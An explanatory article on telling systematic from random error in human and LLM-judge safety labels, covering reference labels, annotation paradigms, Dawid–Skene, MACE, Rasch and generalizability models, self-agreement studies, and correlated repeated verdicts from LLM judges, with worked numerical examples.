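# Separating systematic from random annotator error in safety labels

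## What counts as an error in a safety label

A safety label is a judgement, usually "safe" or "unsafe", about something an AI system has produced, such as a chatbot's reply or the full record of an agent's run. People called annotators read the outputs and label them according to the developer's safety policy, which is a set of written rules for what counts as unsafe. Language models now do much of the same work, and a model in that role is called an LLM judge. Both people and models make random errors as well as systematic ones, which follow a pattern. For instance, an annotator may repeatedly mark polite refusals "unsafe" because the user had asked for something harmful. The two kinds of error cause different problems and need different fixes, so anyone who relies on safety labels has reason to find out which kind they have.

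Developers train models on labelled examples, turn safety labels into reward signals during training, and use labels again to evaluate models, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026). In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, an LLM judge marks each run safe or unsafe, and the headline score is based on how many runs it marks unsafe. Four people, working in pairs, checked 160 of these runs. Pair members agreed on 128 runs (80%), and an individual's label matched the judge's 78.1% of the time. These figures measure disagreement, but identifying which labels are errors requires a standard to compare them with.

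### The reference

The usual definition of error comes from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM's *measurement error* entry, in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. If a trusted standard supplies the reference, the error is known. If the reference is the true value itself, the error exists but its size is unknown. Safety labels are categories and can't be subtracted, so a definition from chemistry suits them better. The *examination error* entry in the Gold Book of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines an error as a disagreement between an observed category and a reference category, and such an error is either present or absent.

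Harmfulness has no calibrated standard, so studies of safety labels use a stand-in as the reference. This may be a label from an expert, a majority vote of several annotators, a trained classifier or an LLM judge. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, takes its reference labels from five language models and keeps an item only if at least four of them agree. Human annotators, ten per item, agreed with these labels 81.6% of the time on average. The four-out-of-five rule removes items that divide the models, but it keeps items on which all five make the same mistake.

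Which stand-in people choose decides whose error a disagreement is. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), annotators relabelled 152 replies, half of which an automated judge had marked safe and half unsafe. They overturned 11.33% of the "unsafe" labels and only 1.67% of the "safe" ones. With the people as reference, the judge is too strict. With the judge as reference, the people are too lenient, and the numbers fit either account. (They are also shares of the judge's labels, not of the truly safe or truly unsafe replies, so they do not give the chance that the judge mislabels a safe reply.)

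Whether a label is an error also depends on the question the annotator was answering. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired replies, marks the safer reply in each pair, even if both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the model GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of these pairs, and it classed 82.2% of the preferred replies as unsafe. If GPT-4o-mini is right, most of the labels are wrong as claims that a reply is safe, but they may still be correct as comparisons.

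### Applying a policy or reporting a view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of setting the annotator's task. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply the one belief set out in the guidelines rather than their own opinions. In descriptive labelling, they report what they themselves think. A company enforcing its content rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how much opinions on hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

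"Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" compares asking annotators for their opinions with asking them to apply a standard, using 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators randomly assigned to three groups of 20. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their average agreement was 73.9%. A second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 93.7%. The third group got the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech but no guidelines, and their agreement was 72.5%, no higher than in the group giving opinions. Telling annotators to apply a standard seems to achieve little unless the standard is detailed enough to apply. Even then, high agreement is evidence only that annotators read the rules the same way, and they may all have misread them.

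Labelling under a safety policy is prescriptive, and the process can be elaborate. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two of five annotators independently label each item using the complete rule set, and a language model assesses it separately. If the case is disputed, a sixth person and a second model each propose an answer, and the three annotators who have not yet labelled the item vote between the proposals without knowing which one came from the model. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in this setting as something to fix, because either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. How often annotators disagree depends on the material. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators labelled replies under a safety policy from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium. They were unanimous on every reply in one test set and on only 64% in another.

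Descriptive labelling leaves less room for error, since the only thing an annotator can get wrong is their own view. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give this idea an exact form. They credit each rater with a stable response set, meaning the answers the rater would consistently endorse when doing the task carefully. The set may hold "safe", "unsafe" or both. For item *i*, let θᵢ be the shares of raters who hold each possible set, let the matrix Eᵢ hold the chances that a lapse of attention turns one set into another, and let Fᵢ hold the chances of picking each single answer from a set when the form permits only one. The distribution of labels that the researcher sees is then

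Oᵢ = Fᵢ(Eᵢθᵢ).

Suppose 40% of raters think only "safe" is reasonable, 30% think only "unsafe" is, 30% would accept either, and nobody makes an error. If the raters who accept either answer all pick "unsafe", 60% of the labels are "unsafe". If they all pick "safe", 30% are. Forcing raters to choose one label can therefore double the share of "unsafe" labels without any errors. The model is less useful for finding bad annotators because it assumes that every rater is equally likely to make an error on a given item, so it can't represent some raters being more careless than others.

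### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreements over safety labels by source. An operational failure occurs when an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out incorrectly, for example by judging the whole conversation when the instructions asked only about the model's reply. Policy ambiguity occurs when the safety policy allows more than one reading. For example, a ban on "offensive language" does not specify whether a lesson may quote such language. Value pluralism occurs when annotators hold different views of what is harmful. Better training and quality control can address operational failures, and rewriting the policy can address ambiguity, but for value pluralism someone must decide how to accommodate the different views.

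Only operational failure counts as an error under every definition. Where a policy permits two readings, an annotator who follows either has broken no rule, and the reference label only records which reading an expert preferred. A label based on the annotator's own values is an error if the task was to apply the policy, but correct if the task was to give an opinion. The categories also overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a vague rule requires choosing whose understanding of it to adopt.

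Using expert labels as the reference does not avoid the difficulty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts using a shared, calibrated rubric. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rated factors, well under the 0.40 that researchers usually take as a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. Their scores differed in a consistent direction, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews they explained their ratings in terms of clinical outlooks that were coherent but incompatible. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common this is, but their ratings do show that an expert's label may reflect one school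 of thought, and that averaging several experts' ratings may produce a score none of them would defend.

### Random and systematic error

Random error is error that no property of the item or the annotator predicts and that might not recur if the judgement were repeated. Systematic error recurs in a predictable direction on a recognisable kind of item or from a recognisable kind of annotator. The distinction comes from measurement, where JCGM defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. The IUPAC Gold Book's *systematic examination error* entry applies the distinction to categories, using an example in which the right answer is "B". A first set of examinations returns some Bs along with nine Cs, eight Ds and four Es, and a second set returns Bs, Cs and Es. The systematic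 error consists of the wrong answers C and E, which appear in both sets, and excludes D, which appears only in the first.

Binary labels don't quite fit the older definitions, because metrologists generally assume that random errors average out to zero. With two labels they can't, since the only possible error on a safe reply is mislabelling it as "unsafe". If an annotator does this by accident one time in ten, the average over endless repeats is 10% unsafe. Most of those repeats would still be right, and for labels it is more useful to test whether the majority is right than whether the errors average out to zero.

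*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) ties random error to reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, and systematic error to validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. It lists ambiguous text as one cause of random error. That seems right when an annotator wavers over an ambiguous item, but an annotator who always chooses the same reading will turn that ambiguity into a systematic difference. The source of a disagreement therefore doesn't determine which kind of error it produces.

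### The basic procedure

To separate the two kinds in a set of safety labels, analysts usually proceed as follows:

1. Choose a reference and obtain its label for each item.
2. Mark every item on which the annotator and the reference disagree.
3. Test whether any feature, meaning a measurable property of the item, the annotator or the labelling task, predicts where the disagreements fall.
4. Treat the disagreement that features predict as systematic, and call the remainder noise.

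This method assumes that the reference is right and the list of features is complete. If the reference is wrong, step 2 picks up its errors along with the annotator's. If a feature is missing from the list, any pattern tied to it ends up in the remainder. Teaching material from Iowa State University describes random error as essentially the part we cannot explain, and adds that the boundary between random and systematic error depends largely on what we know. What counts as "noise" in step 4 therefore depends partly on what the analyst knows.

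Suppose we compare two annotators' labels for 1,000 replies with an accurate reference. Of these replies, 200 are unsafe, and 150 of the 800 safe ones refuse a harmful request. Annotator A flips 10% of labels at random. Annotator B marks 100 of the 150 refusals unsafe and makes no other errors. Each gets 100 labels wrong, so both are 90% accurate, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

When the feature is "the reply is a refusal", B's error rate is 67% on refusals and 0% elsewhere, while A's is 10% on both. Chance doesn't explain B's hundred errors on refusals, since an annotator with A's habits would get only about 15 refusals wrong, give or take about four. If both labelled the whole set again, A would make about a hundred errors, only ten or so of them on the same replies as before, while B would make the same hundred errors again. If the analyst had recorded only the topic of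 each reply, and refusals were spread evenly over topics, B would err on about 10% of replies in every topic, just as A does. The analyst would then wrongly classify B's consistent errors as noise at step 4.

A confusion matrix shows how often an annotator assigns each label to items of each true class. B's matrix shows only part of B's habit, which is that B marks 12.5% of safe replies unsafe and never errs on unsafe ones. If another annotator, C, marked a random 12.5% of the safe replies unsafe and made no other errors, C's matrix would be identical to B's, even though C doesn't treat refusals differently from other replies.

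| Annotator | Errors on 150 refusals | Errors on 650 other safe replies | Errors on 200 unsafe replies | Error rate alone | Error rate of a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 65 | 20 | 10% | 2.8% |
| C | 19 | 81 | 0 | 10% | 3.4% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

These annotators match the types of label noise that Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, set out for machine learning. A's errors are noise completely at random, independent of the item's true class and of its features. C's depend on the true class alone, which the literature confusingly calls noise "at random". B's depend on features of the item as well, and the name for that is noise "not at random". Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, write all of them with a transition matrix, which is the confusion matrix of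 a whole dataset:

T(x) = P(recorded label | true class), for item x.

If C had labelled the dataset, the same matrix would apply to every item. If B had labelled it, the matrix would change with x: a safe reply would have a two-in-three chance of being labelled "unsafe" if it was a refusal and no chance otherwise. Chibane and colleagues expect ordinary human slips to occur completely at random and probably be easy to fix. They expect errors on difficult items to depend on features and be hard to fix. In 2014, Frénay and Kabán judged it unclear which type of error is the most realistic.

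The last column of the table shows why the distinction matters in practice. A majority vote of three independent annotators like A is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same item, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With five such annotators, the rate falls below 0.9%. A majority vote of annotators like B, who all mark the same 100 refusals unsafe, is wrong on 10% of items whether there are three annotators or fifty. Nutrition researchers have the same problem with people's reports of what they eat. The US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program explains in *Types of Measurement Error* that repeat measures cannot reduce systematic error.

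The 2.8% depends on conditional independence, the assumption that, given the true label, one annotator's error carries no information about another's. Annotators like B violate it by making shared errors, which fall on the same items more often than chance would produce. This can happen even if they don't mislabel exactly the same replies. Suppose three annotators each mark any given refusal unsafe with probability two-thirds, independently of one another. Any two of them will both be wrong on 8.3% of the safe replies, where conditional independence would predict 1.6%. The majority vote marks 74% of refusals unsafe, so voting raises the overall error rate from 10% to 11.1%. If an analyst then uses that vote as the reference, an annotator who labels refusals correctly will look like the unreliable one. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) points out that standard aggregation methods treat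 any departure from the consensus as a mistake.

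## Estimating reliability from overlapping and repeated labels

A majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. To weight their votes by reliability instead, an analyst can estimate each annotator's reliability from overlapping and repeated labels. This doesn't require the true labels, which the vote was meant to supply, or require anyone to read the replies. Overlapping labels, where several people judge the same item, show who tends to disagree with the others. Repeated labels, where one person judges the same item twice, show how often that person changes their answer.

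### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method for overlapping labels comes from medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

For safety labels, the model has three parts. Each item *i* has a hidden true label zᵢ, either safe or unsafe. A prevalence π(k) gives the share of items in class k. Each annotator *j* has a confusion matrix θⱼ, in which θⱼ(k, l) is the chance that *j* records label l when the truth is k. The model also assumes conditional independence. If yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator *j* gave item *i*, Bayes' rule then gives

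P(zᵢ = k | all labels on i) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, yᵢ₁) × θ₂(k, yᵢ₂) × θ₃(k, yᵢ₃) × …

An analyst with the confusion matrices could use this formula to work out the true labels. An analyst with the true labels could count up the confusion matrices. Having neither, the analyst starts from a guess and alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. In the expectation step, hold the matrices and the prevalence fixed, and compute the probability that each item is unsafe.
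2. In the maximisation step, hold those probabilities fixed, and recount the matrices and the prevalence. An item with a 67% chance of being unsafe counts as 0.67 of an unsafe item and 0.33 of a safe one.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. For example, if three annotators, P, Q and R, have labelled five replies, the starting guess for each reply can be the share of "unsafe" votes it received.

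| Reply | P | Q | R | Chance of unsafe, starting guess | Chance of unsafe, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | safe | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe | 33% | 13% |

The maximisation step comes first and uses the starting guesses. The five guesses add up to 2.33 unsafe replies and 2.67 safe ones, so the estimated prevalence of unsafe replies is 47%. P marked replies 1, 2 and 3 unsafe. Those three account for 2.00 of the 2.33 unsafe replies and 1.00 of the 2.67 safe ones, so P catches an estimated 86% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags an estimated 37.5% of safe ones. The same calculation gives 71% and 12.5% for Q, and 57% and 25% for R.

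The expectation step comes next. On reply 3, P said "unsafe" while Q and R said "safe". If the reply is truly unsafe, the product in the formula is 0.467 × 0.857 × 0.286 × 0.429 = 0.049. If it is safe, the product is 0.533 × 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.131. The chance that reply 3 is unsafe is therefore 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.131), or 27%.

Replies 3 and 5 each had one "unsafe" vote and started with equal estimates, but the estimates differed after one round. The "safe" votes caused the difference. P seldom misses an unsafe reply, so P's "safe" on reply 5 is strong evidence that the reply is safe. R misses 43% of unsafe replies, so R's "safe" on reply 3 is weaker evidence. An "unsafe" vote from either annotator shifts the odds by the same factor of about 2.3.

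With enough data, the model's most probable label can differ from the majority's. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators put an item in category 1, but the probability that it belongs there is 11%. The probability is low because only 20% of items belong to category 1, the two annotators who chose it also assign it to 40% and 30% of the items that don't belong there, and the third annotator misses only 10% of the items that do.

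The confusion matrices also let the model use annotators whom a vote would handle badly. Someone who marks far too many safe replies unsafe will often disagree with colleagues, but that person's rare "safe" label is highly informative, and the formula weights it accordingly. An annotator who picks labels without regard to the truth has no effect on the result, because their labels change both products by the same factor.

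So the model separates one kind of systematic error, a lean towards one label, from random error. It can't separate other kinds, because errors confined to refusals can produce the same matrix as errors scattered over all safe replies, as with annotators B and C in the earlier example. NUTMEG and multilevel models with demographic terms extend the approach to groups of annotators.

Longer rating scales need more data. On a five-point harm scale, each Dawid–Skene confusion matrix has 20 free entries, and a few hundred items leave most of them with only a handful of observations. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, instead gives each LLM judge one parameter for how well it tells good items from bad and one threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores, for a total of five parameters on this scale. Ahn proves that even when both models are correct, Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach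 the same accuracy.

### Effort and severity

Crowdsourcing raised a different concern, that some workers click through tasks without reading them. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models this behaviour with Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), which assumes that an annotator either tries or guesses on each item. Annotator *j* tries with probability θⱼ and then always gives the true label. Otherwise, the annotator draws a label from a personal distribution ξⱼ, which is the same for every item. For example, one annotator might guess evenly across the labels, while another might always pick the first option on the screen.

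Neither the true labels nor the moments of guessing can be observed, so Hovy and colleagues fit the model by EM, keeping the best fit from 100 random starts. They also tried a version with a prior that favours extreme values of θ, on the view that people either try or don't bother. On three language tasks with expert answers, this version's estimates of θ correlated with annotators' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13 for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. The labels improved less. On the largest task, with 800 items and 164 annotators, accuracy rose from 90% with a majority vote to 93% with the model, and to 95% or 96% when the model skipped the tenth of items with the least certain labels.

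MACE assumes that annotators always choose the correct label when they try, which Hovy and colleagues admit is not true of real annotators. In safety labeling, this simplification can make a misunderstanding look like carelessness. In the earlier example, annotator B marks 100 of 800 safe replies unsafe because they are refusals. MACE can match B's error rates exactly with θ = 0.875 and guesses that are always "unsafe", which makes B look like someone who stops paying attention on one item in eight. In fact, B read every reply but misunderstood the task. With only two labels, a Dawid–Skene matrix and a MACE effort rate fit any better-than-chance annotator equally well, so the analyst has to assume either carelessness or bias because the data can't distinguish them.

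Educational testing supplied a third approach, because examiners differ in how harshly they mark. In the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, every rater has a severity. For a binary safety label the model can be written as

log [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] = hᵢ + sⱼ

where hᵢ is how harmful item *i* is and sⱼ is how severe annotator *j* is. On a borderline reply, with h = 0, an annotator with severity 1 says "unsafe" 73% of the time and one with severity −1 says it 27% of the time. On a plainly harmful reply, with h = 3, the figures are 98% and 88%. Severity therefore shows up mostly in the middle of the scale, and a team that labels only clear cases will learn little about it. Two annotators need not have labelled the same items for the model to compare them, provided that a chain of shared items connects them through other people.

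Severity is relative, because adding 1 to every annotator's severity and subtracting 1 from every item's harmfulness leaves every predicted label unchanged. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the average severity to zero. If a whole team has been trained to be too strict, its average severity will still be zero, and the replies will be estimated as more harmful than they are. The basic model also gives each annotator a single severity across all kinds of content, so B, who is very strict about refusals and not at all strict about anything else, would be estimated as mildly strict about everything.

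### Why three annotators are enough, and when they aren't

It may seem odd that agreement among fallible people can reveal how fallible each of them is. The simplest case shows how it works. Suppose annotator *j* mislabels a share eⱼ of items, the same for safe and unsafe ones, and errors are independent. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. Let m₁₂ be twice their agreement rate minus 1. The expression then factorises:

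m₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

With two annotators there is one equation and two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% fits error rates of 10% and 20%, and it also fits about 15% each. A third annotator brings two more equations and only one more unknown. Multiplying m₁₂ by m₁₃ and dividing by m₂₃ cancels everybody except annotator 1:

(1 − 2e₁)² = m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃

If the true error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, so m₁₂ is 0.48, m₁₃ is 0.32 and m₂₃ is 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, and e₁ is 10% as it should be. (The negative root gives 90%. Three annotators who are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree exactly as often, so the analyst has to assume that people beat chance.)

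Annotators' error rates usually differ between safe and unsafe items, and three annotators are just enough to estimate both rates for each person. Three binary labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so only seven of the frequencies can vary freely. The Dawid–Skene model has seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. Estimating them uses all the information in the frequencies and leaves none for testing whether the errors were independent.

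Assuming independence is a problem when annotators' errors are correlated. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 still have error rates of 10% and 20%, but they misread the same rule and are both wrong on 8% of items, instead of the 2% that independence would predict. Their agreement rises from 74% to 86%, and m₁₂ rises to 0.72, while annotator 3 is unchanged.

| Annotator | True error rate | Estimate when errors are independent | Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors |
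|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 34% |

The formula overestimates the accuracy of the two people who shared a misreading and underestimates the accuracy of the one who didn't. Dawid–Skene and MACE depend on the same assumption and can fail in the same way. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that hard items can cause this failure even when nobody misreads a rule. In a collection of texts that one of them helped to label for names, annotators tended to miss the same difficult names.

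A fourth annotator allows a partial check of whether errors are independent. If they all are, the products m₁₂m₃₄, m₁₃m₂₄ and m₁₄m₂₃ must be equal. If annotator 4 has an error rate of 25%, each product is 0.096. When annotators 1 and 2 share errors as above, the first product rises to 0.144 and the other two don't change. The mismatch shows that some pair's errors are correlated, but not whether that pair is 1 and 2 or 3 and 4.

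The check fails when all the annotators share the same error. Suppose four annotators all wrongly believe that the same 10% of items, a set of refusals, are unsafe, and each also slips at random on 5% of items. Measured against the policy, each is wrong on 14% of items. Measured against their shared belief, each is wrong on only 5%, and those slips are independent. The three products therefore match perfectly, and the model's estimated error rate is 5%. Adding annotators with the same training would only make that estimate more precise. Overlapping labels measure how far each person is from a common standard, but they can't show whether that standard is the policy.

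### Asking the same person twice

Disagreement between annotators mixes random slips with settled differences of judgement. In the earlier example, annotator A slips at random on 10% of replies, while annotator B errs only on refusals. A would disagree on 18% of replies with either B or a second annotator with A's habits. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish two careless annotators from a careless one paired with a biased one.

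Having an annotator label the same items twice measures random error directly, without a reference or a second annotator, but it doesn't measure systematic error. If an annotator has a fixed opinion on each item and slips with probability e, the two passes will differ on a share 2e(1 − e) of the items. A changes 18% of labels on the second pass, which gives back the slip rate of 10%. B changes none.

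Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, puts both comparisons into one equation. Code "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, and write the label that rater *j* gives item *i* on occasion *t* as

xᵢⱼₜ = μ + itemᵢ + raterⱼ + (rater × item)ᵢⱼ + occasionₜ + residualᵢⱼₜ

Here μ is the overall average. The item term is how unsafe people in general find the reply, and in most studies it is the only part of interest. The rater term is the rater's severity. The rater-by-item term captures a person's strictness about particular replies, such as B's strictness about refusals. The occasion term captures a shift between sessions, and the residual is what would change if the same person labeled the reply again under the same conditions. Each term's variance measures how much that term contributes to the spread in the labels.

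In most safety datasets, each annotator labels each item once, so the rater-by-item term, which is systematic, cannot be separated from the residual, which is random. Estimating them separately requires the same annotator to label the same item more than once. The distinction also affects how much extra labels help. Using ten independent annotators instead of one shrinks both terms, while collecting ten labels from one annotator shrinks only the residual.

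Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fit a similar equation to panels of LLM judges choosing between two answers. They split the log-odds of each verdict into terms for the item, the judge's general lean, the effect of a change such as swapping the order of the answers, each judge's own reaction to that change, and a residual. The item term represents the panel's consensus, which they say is not a measure of correctness. Judges trained on similar data may agree for the same wrong reason.

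### How often people change their labels

Researchers rarely report intra-annotator agreement, meaning how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported it. More than half of those concerned machine translation.

They then ran their own test, in which crowdworkers in the United States labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, one of which was deciding whether a post was offensive. Two weeks later the workers labelled the same texts again, and 16 people finished both rounds. On the offence task, people repeated their own label 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. Over all four tasks, self-agreement was 74.2%. Individual rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless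 workers can't account for the result. An earlier study of hate speech, led by the same first author and with a similar interval between rounds, found self-agreement of 74.5%.

In the variance equation for the offence labels, disagreement between two people (31.7%) includes the residual plus their lasting differences, while disagreement between one person's two labels (25.6%) includes only what changes over a fortnight. One person's inconsistency would therefore produce about four-fifths of the disagreement between people, leaving less than a fifth for lasting differences in severity or outlook. If each worker had a fixed opinion and departed from it equally often on every post, the error rate would be about 15%. A major caveat is that Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose texts that earlier annotators had disputed, and people are presumably more consistent on ordinary material.

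Annotators seem to be least consistent when the choice is close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied preferences rather than safety, had ten people choose between two chatbot replies and repeat 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers. They picked the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. These samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. It also suggests that using a single slip rate per person, as in the calculation above, is a simplification.

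Rewording an item instead of repeating it gives a looser test of an annotator's consistency. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found three pairs of prompts in it that they judged equivalent in meaning. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing. Some of those gaps are slips, but others may be steady responses to wording that would recur if the person saw both prompts again, so the 16.7% doesn't measure random error alone. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five members of a research team labelled toxic posts, and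 each gave similar posts the same label 86% to 91% of the time on average, depending on the labelling scheme. That is probably close to the best case, because they were a small team working on their own project.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that annotators in the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent people flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. The scale's upper limit could explain part of the asymmetry, though. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and a random slip on a prompt that deserves 95 will nearly always lower the rating. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, as would be expected if the error were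 random.

Without repeated labels, an analyst can try to estimate self-consistency from single labels. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, show a language model ten of an annotator's labels on offensive comments and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they class the annotator as inconsistent and drop them. This kept about 70% of annotators in one dataset and 55% in another, and the remaining labels were generally easier to predict. B would pass, because the model could easily learn the rule "refusals are unsafe". The method risks dropping people whose views are coherent but unfamiliar to the model. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably tell a justified disagreement from a real inconsistency. In one of their datasets, annotators worked through comments in sets of 20, so each score rests on about ten predictions.

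Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using self-agreement and agreement with others together to infer why people disagree. If people label an item consistently but differ from one another, it should be subjective. If they are neither consistent nor in agreement, it should be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, they asked two experts to classify the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and compared the two agreement rates across these classes. The differences were not significant (p = 0.26). However, the experts also had trouble agreeing with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on the offence task, so the problem could be the proposal or the classifications used to test it. For now, low self-agreement shows that a label is unstable but doesn't establish why.

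### Memory and drift

The interval between the two passes affects the reliability estimate. If it is too short, annotators remember their first labels and repeat them, which makes their judgements look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most of the 56 papers had repeated items within a single session, and 15 gave too little information to work out the interval. They describe two earlier studies that compared different intervals. One, on matching words between translated sentences, used one week, two weeks and a month, and the other used intervals from a few minutes to a few days. In both, annotators became less consistent as the interval lengthened.

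That pattern has two possible explanations. Annotators may be forgetting their earlier answers, in which case the longer interval gives the more accurate figure. Or they may be changing their minds as they learn the policy better or grow used to unpleasant material, in which case the figure from the longer interval counts real change as random error. The direction of the changes helps distinguish the two. If the changes are only slips, moves from "safe" to "unsafe" should be about as common as moves the other way. Among 100 changed labels, chance alone would give a 50–50 split, give or take about five, so a 70–30 split, which fading memory wouldn't produce, would point to drift.

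Drift is more harmful when a whole team drifts together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing content could alter what raters reward. If such effects are independent and centred on a stable judgement, they average out like noise. But if working conditions push most raters the same way for weeks, averaging doesn't remove the shift, and every pair of raters looks more reliable than it is. They offer this as a hypothesis and plan a way to test it, but have no data on the size of the effect. In the variance equation, the shared shift would be an occasion effect, which can't be detected in a dataset labelled in a single stretch.

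### Repeated judgements from a language model

Repeated labels are easy to collect from an LLM judge, which has no memory of its earlier verdicts unless someone supplies them. A common practice is to query the judge several times and take the majority verdict, which makes sense if the errors are independent across queries. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested that assumption in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using 52,500 judgements from seven open-weight models. The models checked whether answers to reasoning questions matched reference answers, and did not judge safety. Each model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts, with sampling randomness set high.

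The verdicts on any one item were strongly alike. Among items with the same true label, the intraclass correlation between two verdicts, ρ, ran from 0.50 to 0.93 on the half of the test where right and wrong answers were equally common. The number of independent verdicts that N correlated ones are worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. However large N becomes, N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand queries are worth less than two independent ones. In the terms of the variance equation, most of a judge's error sits in the rater-by-item term and little in the residual. The judge gets particular items wrong and goes on getting them wrong, and a vote among its own answers mostly returns the first answer.

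This also makes Dawid–Skene-style models fail when analysts treat the repeats as separate annotators. If a judge had a 20% error rate and independent draws, it would give ten wrong verdicts in a row on about one item in ten million. A model that assumes independence therefore gives unanimous verdicts a probability of being correct close to 1. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings, across models, prompts and two sets of items. It underestimated the total error rate (the rate of accepting wrong answers plus the rate of rejecting right ones) in all 42, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the value computed from human labels.

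Their remedy is a beta-binomial model. Each item gets its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1. For truly negative items the curve's average is ε₀, the rate of wrongly accepting, and for truly positive ones it is 1 − ε₁, where ε₁ is the rate of wrongly rejecting. If π is the share of truly positive items, the number k of positive verdicts out of N follows

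k ~ (1 − π) BetaBin(N, ε₀s, (1 − ε₀)s) + π BetaBin(N, (1 − ε₁)s, ε₁s), with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

When ρ is near 0, all items of a class have nearly the same probability, and the verdicts behave like independent draws. As ρ approaches 1, each item's probability moves close to 0 or 1, so the judge nearly always gives the same verdict when it sees an item again. Estimating ρ as well raises the minimum number of verdicts per item from three to five.

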